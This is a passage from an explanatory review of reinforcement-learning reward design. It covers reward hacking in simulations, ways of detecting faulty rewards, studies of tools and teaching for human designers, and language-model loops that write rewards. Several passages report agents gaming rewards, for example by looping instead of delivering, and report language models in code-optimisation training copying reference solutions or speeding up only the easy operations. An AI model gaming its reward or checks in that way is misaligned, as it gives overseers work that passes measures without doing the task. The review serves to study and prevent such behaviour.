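| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

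The most worrying result is that agents' behaviour can change suddenly as their networks get larger. When the reward was average speed, agents with small networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, the agents stopped their cars on the slip road instead. A designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of this change.

Like larger networks, finer control over acceleration could lower the true return. This happened in the traffic simulation, with little change in the written reward. In River Raid, the reward with too little weight on smooth movement seemed harmless as networks grew, but with longer training the true return rose at first and then fell.

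Pan and colleagues also checked whether the faulty rewards were simply bad stand-ins for the true ones. In most cases, the written and true returns had a clear positive correlation, even across trajectories from fully trained agents. So a positive correlation doesn't rule out reward hacking.

The five falls all count as failures only if one accepts the chosen true rewards. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They still scored worse on the true reward, because restrictions without visible signs of infection are politically damaging. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but spent more on insulin than they saved in hospital visits. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator but instead makes the patient's health the true reward and the proxy one that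 prioritises the cost of insulin. The experiments show that optimising one reward can damage another, but someone still has to decide which reward matters.

Later work confirms the basic finding. *Correlated Proxies* repeated three of the simulations with five random seeds each and compared the trained agents with an existing policy, such as a model of human driving. These are the median true returns, where higher is better:

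| Simulation | Existing policy | Trained on the faulty reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The link between ability and hacking is less regular. An agent that can earn its reward by doing the task has less to gain from a loophole, so a weak agent on a hard task may hack more. *Kevin* (2025) describes this in language models trained to write fast code for graphics chips. A small model often copied the reference solution it was meant to improve. A larger one still sometimes sped up only the easy operations and left the computationally demanding ones alone. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to hacking.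 But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), the smaller models hacked less than most of the larger ones, much as Pan and colleagues would predict. A designer should therefore try both stronger agents and harder versions of the task.

Full training runs may not always be necessary. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when a language model will start to hack its reward from patterns in earlier reference runs. The predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates, but the paper recommends the method mainly for comparing risks, not as an exact substitute for training.

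Automatic alarms are less promising so far. Pan and colleagues tested three that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each did poorly on at least one of five tasks, ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### A routine for training runs

A more dependable safeguard is to track a task metric that the reward never uses. The agent gains nothing by gaming that metric, so it can reveal problems that don't show up in the reward. The designer should also log each reward term separately. This invented log is for a delivery robot that is rewarded for speed, penalized for energy use, and given a reward of 10 when a sensor at the door detects it. The run ends on arrival, and all rewards are averages per run.

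| Training steps | Speed | Energy | Arrival | Total reward | Parcels received per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | −30 | 2 | −8 | 19 |
| 2 million | 45 | −28 | 6 | 23 | 58 |
| 4 million | 80 | −25 | 3 | 58 | 27 |
| 8 million | 110 | −22 | 0 | 88 | 0 |

After two million steps, the robot reaches its destination less and less often, because it has learned to drive laps of a long corridor. Arriving would end the run and stop the reward for speed. The total reward rises throughout, so a plot of it would look like successful training.

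The last column comes from the people waiting for parcels. Here it largely agrees with the arrival term, but it wouldn't if the robot learned to set off the door sensor without handing anything over. All three terms could then look good even though nobody got a parcel.

The designer next has to find out whether the reward or the learning algorithm is at fault. One way is to score a good delivery with the same reward. If it gets 40 for speed, −25 for energy and 10 for arrival, its return is 25, far below the 88 the trained robot gets for driving laps. The reward is then at fault, because it scores laps above a good delivery. If the good delivery had scored more than the trained robot, the algorithm would have failed to find the better behaviour. Knox and colleagues point out that readers of driving papers often can't tell which is at fault. Of the eight papers with shaping rewards that they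 studied closely, only three reported the return of the trained agents.

The designer can find out what each term does through ablation, which means removing or rescaling one term at a time and training again. The versions should be compared on the task metric, since their reward totals come from different formulas. Removing single terms can mislead if two of them do the same job. If a robot loses reward for both collisions and repair costs, removing either term may change nothing, even though removing both could be disastrous.

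Retraining for every change is expensive. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, get some of the same information from a single agent. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. MacGlashan and colleagues estimate it separately for each term and add up the results:

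Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

A term's influence is how much the agent's preferred action would change without that term. A term may have little influence because another outweighs it, or because it gives about the same reward whatever the agent does. A term of the second kind can make up most of the return without affecting the agent's choices. Influence measures only the next small improvement in the policy, so an ablation is still the better guide to what a retrained agent would do. Learning several estimates is also harder than learning one. The simplest version of the method performed worse than the standard algorithm and needed two technical changes to match it.

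The important runs need repeating with several random seeds, because a single success or failure may be luck. They also need repeating with at least two algorithms, since most of the participants Booth and colleagues could check had overfitted their rewards to a particular algorithm. Removing, halving and doubling each of three terms gives nine variants, or ten rewards including the original. Training on each with five seeds and two algorithms takes 100 runs. At 12 hours each, the low end of the range for Selder and colleagues' simulated arm, the runs would take 50 days one after another. A designer can screen the variants with a few runs each and save the full set for the best two or three.

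Those final runs should last longer than the ones used for tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually tune with short runs and then train the final agent for longer, and new behaviour can appear during the extra training. In the invented log, a designer who always stopped at two million steps would have approved the reward.

The task metric can also lose its value as a check. Someone who tries fifty rewards and keeps the one with the best score may have found one that just happens to suit the test layouts. Setting some layouts aside and using them only once, at the end, helps guard against this.

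### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even long training runs can't show how an agent will behave in settings that the simulator leaves out. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer named Alice tests her robot on grass and dirt, and it later drives into lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat her reward as evidence of what she wanted in the settings she had in mind, and remain uncertain about what she wanted in others.

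They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training setting:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[true return in training])

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and w* for the weights she wants. The expected return is what the robot would earn under w* by following w̃, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given what she wrote.

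In Alice's case, the robot can learn that she prefers dirt to grass, because a different preference would have made her reward work badly in training. It learns nothing about lava, because any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training.

Suppose the possible weights on lava are −20, 0 and 20, all equally likely, and each step costs 1. The robot can take six steps and cross one cell of lava, or take ten steps and go round:

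| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −26 | −6 | 14 | −6 | −26 |
| Round the lava | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that treats the missing penalty as 0 drives through, and so does one that maximises the average. Only a robot that plans for the worst case goes round, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with cautious planning.

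The tests used grid maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it could identify each type of terrain directly. In another test, some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, and Alice's reward depended on those labels instead of the raw readings. The robot then had to find a formula for the raw readings that produced the same behaviour, and work out how uncertain to be about it.

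This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. The method also assumes that Alice's reward works well in the training setting and that any errors are random. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study met neither condition.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same inference to make the designer's job easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers the common reward that best explains them all. In two user studies, this took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for every environment. It also reduced regret, the true return lost compared with the best behaviour, by 69.8 per cent in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered.

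### Searching for settings where the reward misleads

A cautious robot copes with a gap in the reward, but it would be better to show the gap to the designer. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a program that does this in a loop:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current set of environments.
2. The program infers which true rewards are plausible, as in inverse reward design.
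3. It searches many possible environments for the one that should reduce its uncertainty most.
4. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward.

The program looks for environments where the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, because it would learn nothing from one where they all lead to the same behaviour. The current reward often fails in the environments the program finds.

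He and Dragan tried the search on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward had six terms, and the environments differed in where the other cars and obstacles were. They compared the search with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the search led to better rewards than either alternative. The scenes it selected didn't always look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

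He and Dragan then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote rewards over four rounds with each method. The researchers counted seven kinds of driving violation, such as collisions and leaving the road, in environments that the experts had not seen. Rewards written with the help of the search led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the most useful environments involved no violation, only a car that narrowly missed another, so a program that searched for violations would have passed over them.

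This is encouraging evidence from one small task. The method can find a problem only if the environment generator can produce it, so it would not have shown Alice the problem with lava unless someone had put lava in the simulator. The method must also work out the best behaviour for many rewards in many environments. He and Dragan used a fast planner for this, and say that training an agent from scratch each time would be impractical.

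### When is it legitimate to change the reward?

This testing seems to lead back to trial and error, in which the designer watches an agent, dislikes what it does and edits the reward. Knox and colleagues object to this because the reward defines the problem, and a designer shouldn't change the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. The edited reward may also be overfitted to the algorithm and length of training used in the tests.

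They accept only two exceptions: tuning a separate shaping reward, which is part of the solution, and correcting the task reward when an agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of the task. Applied to the delivery robot, their rule gives answers like these:

| What the designer sees | Change to consider | Is it legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks a vase | Add a penalty for breakages | Yes, if people would object whichever algorithm had trained it |
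| The robot learns too slowly | Add a reward for approaching the door | Only as a separate shaping reward |
| The robot stands still to avoid collisions | Lower the collision penalty | Only for part of training, with the full penalty restored later |
| The robot exploits a bug in the simulator | Add a penalty for using the bug | Better to fix the simulator |

If nobody has written down the true objective, it is hard to tell a correction to the objective from a change that only helps the agent learn, because almost any adjustment can pass for a new understanding of the task. One practical test is whether the change can be described as two trajectories that the old reward ranks in the wrong order, without mentioning the agent or the algorithm. "A delivery that breaks a vase should score less than one that takes an extra step" passes this test. "PPO does better with a weight of 0.3" fails because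 it is about the algorithm, so that change belongs with the shaping reward.

He and Dragan's loop mostly passes this test, although the designer revises the reward after watching the robot. Their planner searches for the best behaviour under the written reward, so bad driving is more likely to reveal a fault in the reward than a quirk of a learning algorithm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates a similar kind of revision. It trains an agent on the written reward, collects judgments of whether the agent's trajectory is better than one from a safe reference policy, and uses them to learn a correction to add to the reward. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too generous. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though a computer model made the comparisons instead of people.

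After a legitimate change, the designer should rerun all the trajectory tests, because a new penalty can alter the break-even crash rate or make standing still the best policy. The designer also needs to retrain any algorithms being compared on the new reward, with the same opportunity to tune the shaping rewards for each.

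## Does guidance, teaching or feedback make people better at writing rewards?

In studies of some tools that give designers feedback, people who used the tools generally ended up with better rewards, though the studies were small or artificial. There is much less evidence for written advice and teaching, because studies of those seldom look at the rewards people go on to write.

### Written advice

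A designer who looks for advice will find rules that contradict each other. Sutton and Barto say to leave methods out of the reward, while Selder and colleagues say to start with a term that guides the agent towards its target. Sowerby and colleagues recommend a penalty on every step, while *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* recommends turning costs into positive rewards. The support for these rules also varies:

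| Advice | Who gives it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outcomes, not methods | Sutton and Barto; Russell and Norvig | Argument and examples |
| Start with a term that guides the agent to the target | Selder and colleagues | 517 trained policies for a simulated arm, then a check on two new tasks |
| Penalise every step | Sowerby and colleagues | Calculations and training runs on a chain of 60 states |
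| Turn costs into rewards between 0 and 1 | *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* | A fault seen in a simulated pendulum; the change slowed optimisation |
| Add hints only as changes in a potential | Ng and colleagues | A proof that the best policy stays the same; mixed results on learning speed |

Considering what can end a run resolves most of the disagreement about positive and negative rewards. A penalty on every step encourages an agent to end the run soon, which helps if runs end at the goal, as on Sowerby and colleagues' chain, but does harm if they end in failure, as with the pendulum. Positive rewards have the opposite effect. A walking robot's run can end at the goal or in failure, so neither penalties nor positive rewards are a safe default, and the designer has to calculate the returns.

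Whether to keep a reward simple or add hints depends largely on how often an untrained agent succeeds, which a designer can measure beforehand. If the agent succeeds in 20 out of 1,000 runs, a sparse reward already gives the algorithm something to learn from. If it never succeeds in 1,000 runs, its true success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, and the designer needs a hint, a better starting policy or an easier starting point.

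Any tests of these rules have been on agents, so they show what happens when a reward follows a rule, not whether people who read the rule write better rewards. Booth and colleagues' experiment suggests that knowledge may not be enough. All 30 participants had some training in reinforcement learning, yet 97 per cent added shaping rewards to a task that agents could learn without them. Some may not have known the textbook rule. But one participant, P23, explained why it was a mistake to reward an agent for being hungry but not thirsty, and then submitted a function that did so.

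The longer written procedures have the same gap. Shi and Knox intend their three-step method for non-experts but don't report whether non-experts can follow it. Most people could probably answer its questions about pairs of taxi trips, but drawing a causal graph that leaves out no important cause looks much harder, and the method can't detect an omission. Knox and colleagues applied their eight checks to driving rewards themselves and found serious faults in published work, but another designer might choose different trajectories or forget an outcome.

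### Courses, contests and school lessons

A limited search of the education literature found no controlled study that taught people rules for writing rewards and then tested the rewards they wrote. The studies it found mostly measured how much learners said they knew about reinforcement learning, or how well they could describe it.

Classes that use DeepRacer would suit such a study. DeepRacer is a 1/18-scale self-driving car that learners train in an online simulator. In the student version, they choose a track, an algorithm and a reward function, according to AWS, the Amazon cloud-computing business that runs it. The car's performance on the track is a measure of success separate from the reward.

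Bromall, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Racing to build your AI skills*, studied a DeepRacer contest at a private university in Pennsylvania. Forty-three students signed up and had a two-hour training session, then about six weeks to train their cars with help from staff. On a five-point scale, their average confidence that they could write and implement a reinforcement learning model rose from 3.35 to 3.91.

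That is a small rise, and it may not come from the teaching. Twenty-four students gave usable answers before the contest and 11 afterwards, and only nine completed both surveys. Eleven students dropped out, so keen and successful students probably made up a larger share of the second survey. There was no comparison group. Bromall and colleagues also included a car's fastest lap and its ability to stay on the track in their assessment, but these depend on the algorithm's settings and the training time as well as on the reward.

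They also describe an earlier DeepRacer course at four universities. More than 80 per cent of its 48 students said the races motivated them, but only half strongly agreed the races helped them learn. Students' enthusiasm for a contest is therefore a poor measure of what they can do.

University courses can cover reinforcement learning without measuring how well students write rewards. *Bridging the Gap Between Theoretical and Practical Reinforcement Learning in Undergraduate Education* (2025) describes a course that combined lectures with coding exercises in simulated environments. Its summary reports improvements in understanding, debugging, parameter tuning and model evaluation, based on student surveys, instructors' feedback and course results, but doesn't mention reward design.

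Several projects introduce children to reinforcement learning. In *TrainYourSnakeAI* (Hinojosa, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), 71 middle-school pupils set the parameters for an agent that learns to play Snake. Of the 50 pupils who had not known about reinforcement learning, 30 could describe it adequately afterwards. *Balancing Act* describes a pilot in which 13- to 16-year-olds worked with a LEGO car and a simulated robot that balances a ball on a beam. The researchers judged learning from what the pupils wrote after the activities.

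*Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026) is the only school study here with a control group. Pupils aged 11 and 12 acted as the agent in a platform game and had to work out how they were scored. Each marshmallow they collected added 5 or 10 points, and each move subtracted 1. Thirty-eight pupils played the game, while a control group of 64 attended workshops on other computing topics. Familiarity with the term "reward function" rose significantly more among those who played.

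This is better evidence that the lesson had an effect, because the pupils in the other workshops filled in the same questionnaires. But the pupils rated their own familiarity, and hearing a term in a lesson will probably make it sound familiar. They also never wrote a reward. Finding out how a score works may be a useful first step, since it makes a player notice how points add up over a game. Most of Booth and colleagues' participants did not mention how points add up.

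Booth and colleagues' experiment would make a good test of teaching. Half the participants could have a lesson on adding up the return of an agent that idles or loops, and the other half an equally long lesson on something else. Everyone would then write a reward for Hungry-Thirsty, and value iteration would show whether it was valid. Without such a lesson, 47 per cent of participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were far apart. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement, a study would need about 70 people in each group if the lesson raised this figure to 70 per cent, or about 17 if it raised the figure to 90 per cent.

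### Choosing a reward with the help of a score

Researchers have tested tools more directly. Two studies used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which scores how well a reward's ranking of trajectory pairs matches a person's. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. All 11 had done research in reinforcement learning, and about a quarter had used it at work.

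The participants learned the rules of the task, played it themselves, and watched clips of 12 trajectories in the order in which a domain expert had supposedly ranked them. They then saw pairs of reward functions and had to pick the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. Each participant did this with three different amounts of help:

| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Reported workload, 1 to 7 |
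|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their TAC scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, their scores and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better on the task metric, both at the end of training and over training as a whole. Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while three others chose correctly every time. The improvements in both success and workload were statistically significant. Most participants liked the version with the plot best, and two liked the score on its own least because it gave too little information.

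The gain is large, but the study made the score unusually reliable. The researchers produced the ranking from the task metric instead of asking a human expert, then used the same metric to decide which reward was better. TAC was therefore comparing each reward with the standard used to judge it. The score would probably help less with a ranking from a real expert, who would make some mistakes and might care about things the metric leaves out.

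Most of the choices were also between a reward that partly worked and one that barely worked at all. One pair, with the four numbers in the same order as before, was [0, 0, 10, 10] and [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1]. The first is the task metric multiplied by ten, and agents trained on it were fed for about 50 of the 200 steps on average. The second gives 0.2 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which an agent can get by staying at the water, and agents trained on it were fed for fewer than two steps. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward did about this badly.

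That large difference makes it more worrying that practitioners without the score picked the wrong function about a third of the time. It also means the study provides little evidence about whether TAC can help someone choose between two fairly good rewards.

Participants with the score could do well by picking the higher one each time. The study therefore shows that practitioners will use such a score, but not that it helped them understand the rewards. If the ranked trajectories left out something important, such as collisions, trusting the score could lead them to a bad choice.

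Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because the paper doesn't give the order in which participants did the three conditions. They took about twice as long without the score as with it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which someone has to do before TAC can be used.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

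*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* comes closer to real reward design. Another 11 practitioners tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. They chose weights for eight existing terms, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely, but could not add terms of their own.

One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants watched 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return of both trajectories in each pair, so they could check whether the preferred one scored higher. Six of the eleven participants, chosen at random, also saw the TAC score.

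The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and tested them in 125 landings. A landing was successful if at least one leg touched down on the pad. These are all 11 results, in order of the final TAC score:

| TAC of the final reward | Did the participant see TAC while tuning? | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
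| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

Agents trained with the rewards landed successfully 63 per cent of the time on average in the group with TAC and 20 per cent in the group without it. The 20 per cent comes entirely from one person's reward, because the other four never produced a successful landing.

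With groups this small, luck could explain much of the difference. The standard errors are 18 percentage points for the group with TAC and 20 for the group without, so the standard error of the difference is about 27 points. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether TAC helps. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it does harm, would give about 0.08. If one more person without TAC had written a reward that led to a landing on the pad every time, even the one-sided value would have been about 0.2.

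The group with TAC also rated its experience of reward design slightly higher, at 5.8 against 5.0 on a scale of 1 to 7. This difference wasn't significant, but a test on 11 people could detect only a large difference.

Using a researcher as the expert can't easily explain why one group did better, because the expert judged the clips without seeing any rewards or scores, and both groups worked from the same preferences. It does limit how far the result applies. The researcher knew that the aim was an accurate landing, which was also how the study measured success. An outside expert might be less consistent, or might care more about fuel or a gentle touchdown.

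The individual rewards show when TAC helps. The three with the lowest scores each contained a basic error. One gave the agent 20 points for crashing. The other two rewarded it for moving away from the pad, because the participants gave a positive weight to the distance term, which measured the change in distance and so needed a negative one.

One of these two could see the TAC score and still submitted the reward after 16 rounds of tuning. A designer can tell from a low score that something is wrong, but not which term is responsible. A test that moved the lander one metre further from the pad and checked that the reward went down would have found the error at once.

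Higher scores did not guarantee success either, as rewards that scored between 0.6 and 0.75 had success rates from 0 to 100 per cent. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It may have given the agent too little to learn from, or the agent may have learned to land safely away from the pad for the same reward.

People found the work easier with the TAC score. They rated their workload 2.8 on average, compared with 4.1 without it, a statistically significant difference. But the work was still slow, and they averaged 44 rounds of tuning with TAC and 50 without it.

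Someone with 148 recorded preferences may not need to tune the weights by hand. The researchers also had a program choose weights for the same eight terms so that the returns matched the expert's preferences as closely as possible. Agents trained on these rewards landed successfully 70 per cent of the time on average, about the same as agents trained on rewards from people with TAC. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's standard reward landed successfully every time, so the eight terms were good enough and the difficulty was in choosing the weights.

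### Writing one reward for each environment

Other tools change how people design rewards. A program by He and Dragan, which searches for environments where a reward may fail, helped 14 robotics experts write rewards that led to fewer driving violations. Ratner and colleagues let people design a separate reward for each environment and used a program to combine them.

Suppose a garden robot loses points for crossing gravel, grass and mud. One garden has only gravel and grass, and another has only grass and mud. Someone who writes a single reward for both must choose three numbers together, and a change that fixes the route in one garden may spoil it in the other. Writing a separate reward for each garden is easier, such as −1 for gravel and −3 for grass in the first, and −1 for grass and −5 for mud in the second.

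The two penalties for grass differ, so averaging them would make little sense. But if every cell has one of these surfaces, only the ratios between the penalties affect the route, so penalties of −1, −3 and −15 would produce the right routes in both gardens. Ratner and colleagues' program finds this kind of answer by inferring, from the routes that each reward produces, which common rewards would make all those routes good.

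They tested the method in two main studies with US participants recruited online. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set the weights for five grid maps. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both methods, and the researchers tested the resulting rewards in new environments.

| Measure, averaged over both studies | Separate rewards compared with one joint reward |
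|---|---|
| Time taken | 51.4% less |
| Regret in new environments | 69.8% less |
| Rating for ease of use | 84.6% higher |

In the grid study, everyone designed the separate rewards first. This order probably worked against the new method, designing rewards separately, because people had already practised on the same maps when they wrote the joint reward. But it could have helped the new method if people were tired or bored by the second half. The arm study varied the order, because a pilot had shown strong learning effects, and found the same advantages, so the order is unlikely to explain the result.

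To test whether the improvement came from the inference program rather than from splitting up the task, Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the joint rewards. This improved them, but the separate rewards still led to significantly less regret.

They then changed the grid maps to find out when the method helps. It worked best when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With all five on every map, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one, and with only two, both methods were easy. Separate rewards saved time when there were five maps, but the difference wasn't significant with three, seven or nine. Averaged over both sets of follow-up tests, separate rewards cut time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent, which was less than in the main studies.

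The participants had an advantage over most designers because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take and asked them to find weights that produced it. The researchers could then score every reward against a known answer, but participants did not have to decide what the robot should do. A planner also calculated each robot's path, so participants could see the effect of a new weight without waiting for an agent to train.

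## Do language models write better rewards than people, and do design rules help them?

Language models have written rewards that beat the handwritten ones supplied with many robotics benchmarks, usually after a program trained dozens or hundreds of agents to find out which rewards worked. The people who wrote the benchmark rewards did not work under the same conditions. Researchers have rarely tested a design rule by itself, so there is little evidence on whether such rules help a model.

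### The Eureka loop

Most later work builds on Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023. It automates trial-and-error reward design:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each one.
3. The program scores every agent on the task metric and keeps the reward whose agent did best.
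4. GPT-4 receives that reward, along with a summary of how each term and the task metric changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

After five rounds, the program returns the best reward it found. The summary helps the model identify which term is at fault. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, the agent has probably not learned to influence it, so the model can rescale or replace the term. The prompts contain only generic advice on design and formatting, such as returning each term separately.

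### Four hundred attempts against one

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 24 tasks, which appears to be where the paper's headline figure of 83 per cent comes from. The average improvement in normalised score was 52 per cent.

The human rewards were the ones published with the benchmarks, one per task, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka ran five separate searches of 80 rewards, so it could try up to 400 per task, and it chose between them using the same metric as the final comparison. Ma and colleagues don't report how many versions the human designers tried.

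The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward, so a single lucky run can't explain Eureka's lead.

The amount of search can decide who wins. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, ran a similar loop with the language model Qwen3-Max and varied the number of rounds. Ant is a four-legged robot scored on forward speed, and AllegroHand is a task for a robot hand:

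| Rewards tried | Ant | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 |
| 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
| 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 |
| 112 | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Human reward | 6.3 | 11.4 |

The search easily beat the human reward within 16 attempts on AllegroHand, but was still behind after 48 on Ant. None of these comparisons gave a person the same number of training runs and the same reports on each reward term, as a fair comparison would.

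### Six methods and thirty design choices

Researchers have since proposed many changes to the loop. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges past rewards in a tree so that the search can return to an earlier idea. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can interpret images to watch the trained agent and describe what went wrong. Both papers report better results than Eureka, but they use different language models, tasks and training settings.

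The BIRD benchmark, from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), compared six methods under more equal conditions. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 agents in five rounds of eight, except searches with the CARD method, which trained four. The 21 tasks came from four suites: MuJoCo (simple moving bodies), Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), Assistax (a robot arm helping a person, for example by feeding or washing them) and HumanoidBench.

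REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines good ones, did best overall. It lost only on HumanoidBench, to Lee and colleagues' method. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than one might expect given that it used about a tenth as much training. The benchmark compared automated methods only with one another, so it provides no new evidence on how they compare with people.

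The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks with five random seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a reward by the agent from the point in training when it earned the most of that reward, instead of the agent at the end
- giving the model its feedback in summarised form
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the search

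All four concern how to run the search, not what a reward should contain. There was no clear benefit from choices closer to design advice, such as adding reward-engineering tips to the prompt, splitting the task into subtasks, or asking the model to describe its design before writing code. Even feedback on individual reward terms, which Ma and colleagues considered important, made no clear difference.

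The researchers conclude that choices based on intuition often fail to carry over to new tasks and methods. Several of the ideas that failed were their own. This is a good reason to distrust a design tip that has worked in only one paper. But an unclear effect may still be real. The researchers tried 24 combinations of choices to build a new method, and the result included both subtasks and a written design. On the four tasks used to develop it, the new method's success rate was 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of Lee and colleagues' method. A version that selected rewards by the benchmarks' own measures ranked first across all 21 tasks.

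### Do the rules themselves help?

BIRD's result for reward-engineering tips is the closest thing to a test of design rules, but it can't settle whether rules help people, because selecting the best of many attempts can hide a rule's benefit. Suppose a rule doubles the chance that a single reward works, from 20 to 40 per cent. A person who tries four rewards, about as many as Booth and colleagues' participants tried, would find a working one 87 per cent of the time instead of 59. A program that tries 40 would almost always find one with or without the rule.

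The standard advice was probably also in a language model's training data, so repeating it in the prompt may add little, whereas a student may be seeing it for the first time. BIRD also covered only robot control, and it didn't vary the model that wrote the rewards.

Chang and colleagues went further than generic tips and gave the model three roles. They prompted it to write unconventional rewards as the Explorer and to combine two good rewards as the Evolver. As the Guardian, it was told to use "well-established, reliable reward design principles", prefer simple terms and avoid reward hacking. On AllegroHand, agents trained on the Guardian's rewards scored 18.8 on average, compared with 17.7 for the Evolver's and 4.9 for the Explorer's.

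This is weaker support for stating principles than it looks, because the roles also differ in how they treat the best reward found so far. The Guardian starts from that reward and must keep its main logic, while the Explorer has to depart from it. Small changes to a good reward will usually produce another good reward, whatever principles the prompt contains. Chang and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed the Guardian, especially on a difficult hand task, but that also removed the instruction to make careful changes to the best reward. They did not test a Guardian prompt with only the principles deleted.

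Lee and colleagues provide a cleaner test of one rule, breaking a task into subtasks. On two tasks, they first added video analysis without subtasks, then added the subtasks. Adding the subtasks raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.0 but hardly changed how well the behaviour matched the instructions. BIRD found no clear benefit from putting subtasks in the prompt across its nine tasks, so the gain may depend on the task. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, extend the idea by using one reward for choosing subtasks and another for carrying them out. They prove that these two rewards can express more than a single reward on states and actions can, partly because the reward for choosing a subtask can depend on which subtask came before.

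Researchers could isolate the effect of a rule by asking a model for several hundred Hungry-Thirsty rewards, putting the rule in half of the prompts, and using value iteration to count how many rewards in each half were valid. This would take little compute because they wouldn't have to train any agents. They also wouldn't be searching for the best rewards, so selection couldn't hide the rule's effect.

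### High scores and strange behaviour

All these comparisons depend on how researchers score the trained agents. To check the scores, two of BIRD's authors watched 257 clips and rated how fully each agent had completed its task. They also rated most clips for how natural the behaviour looked. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, though they knew the purpose of the study. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, with both averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

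| Suite | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
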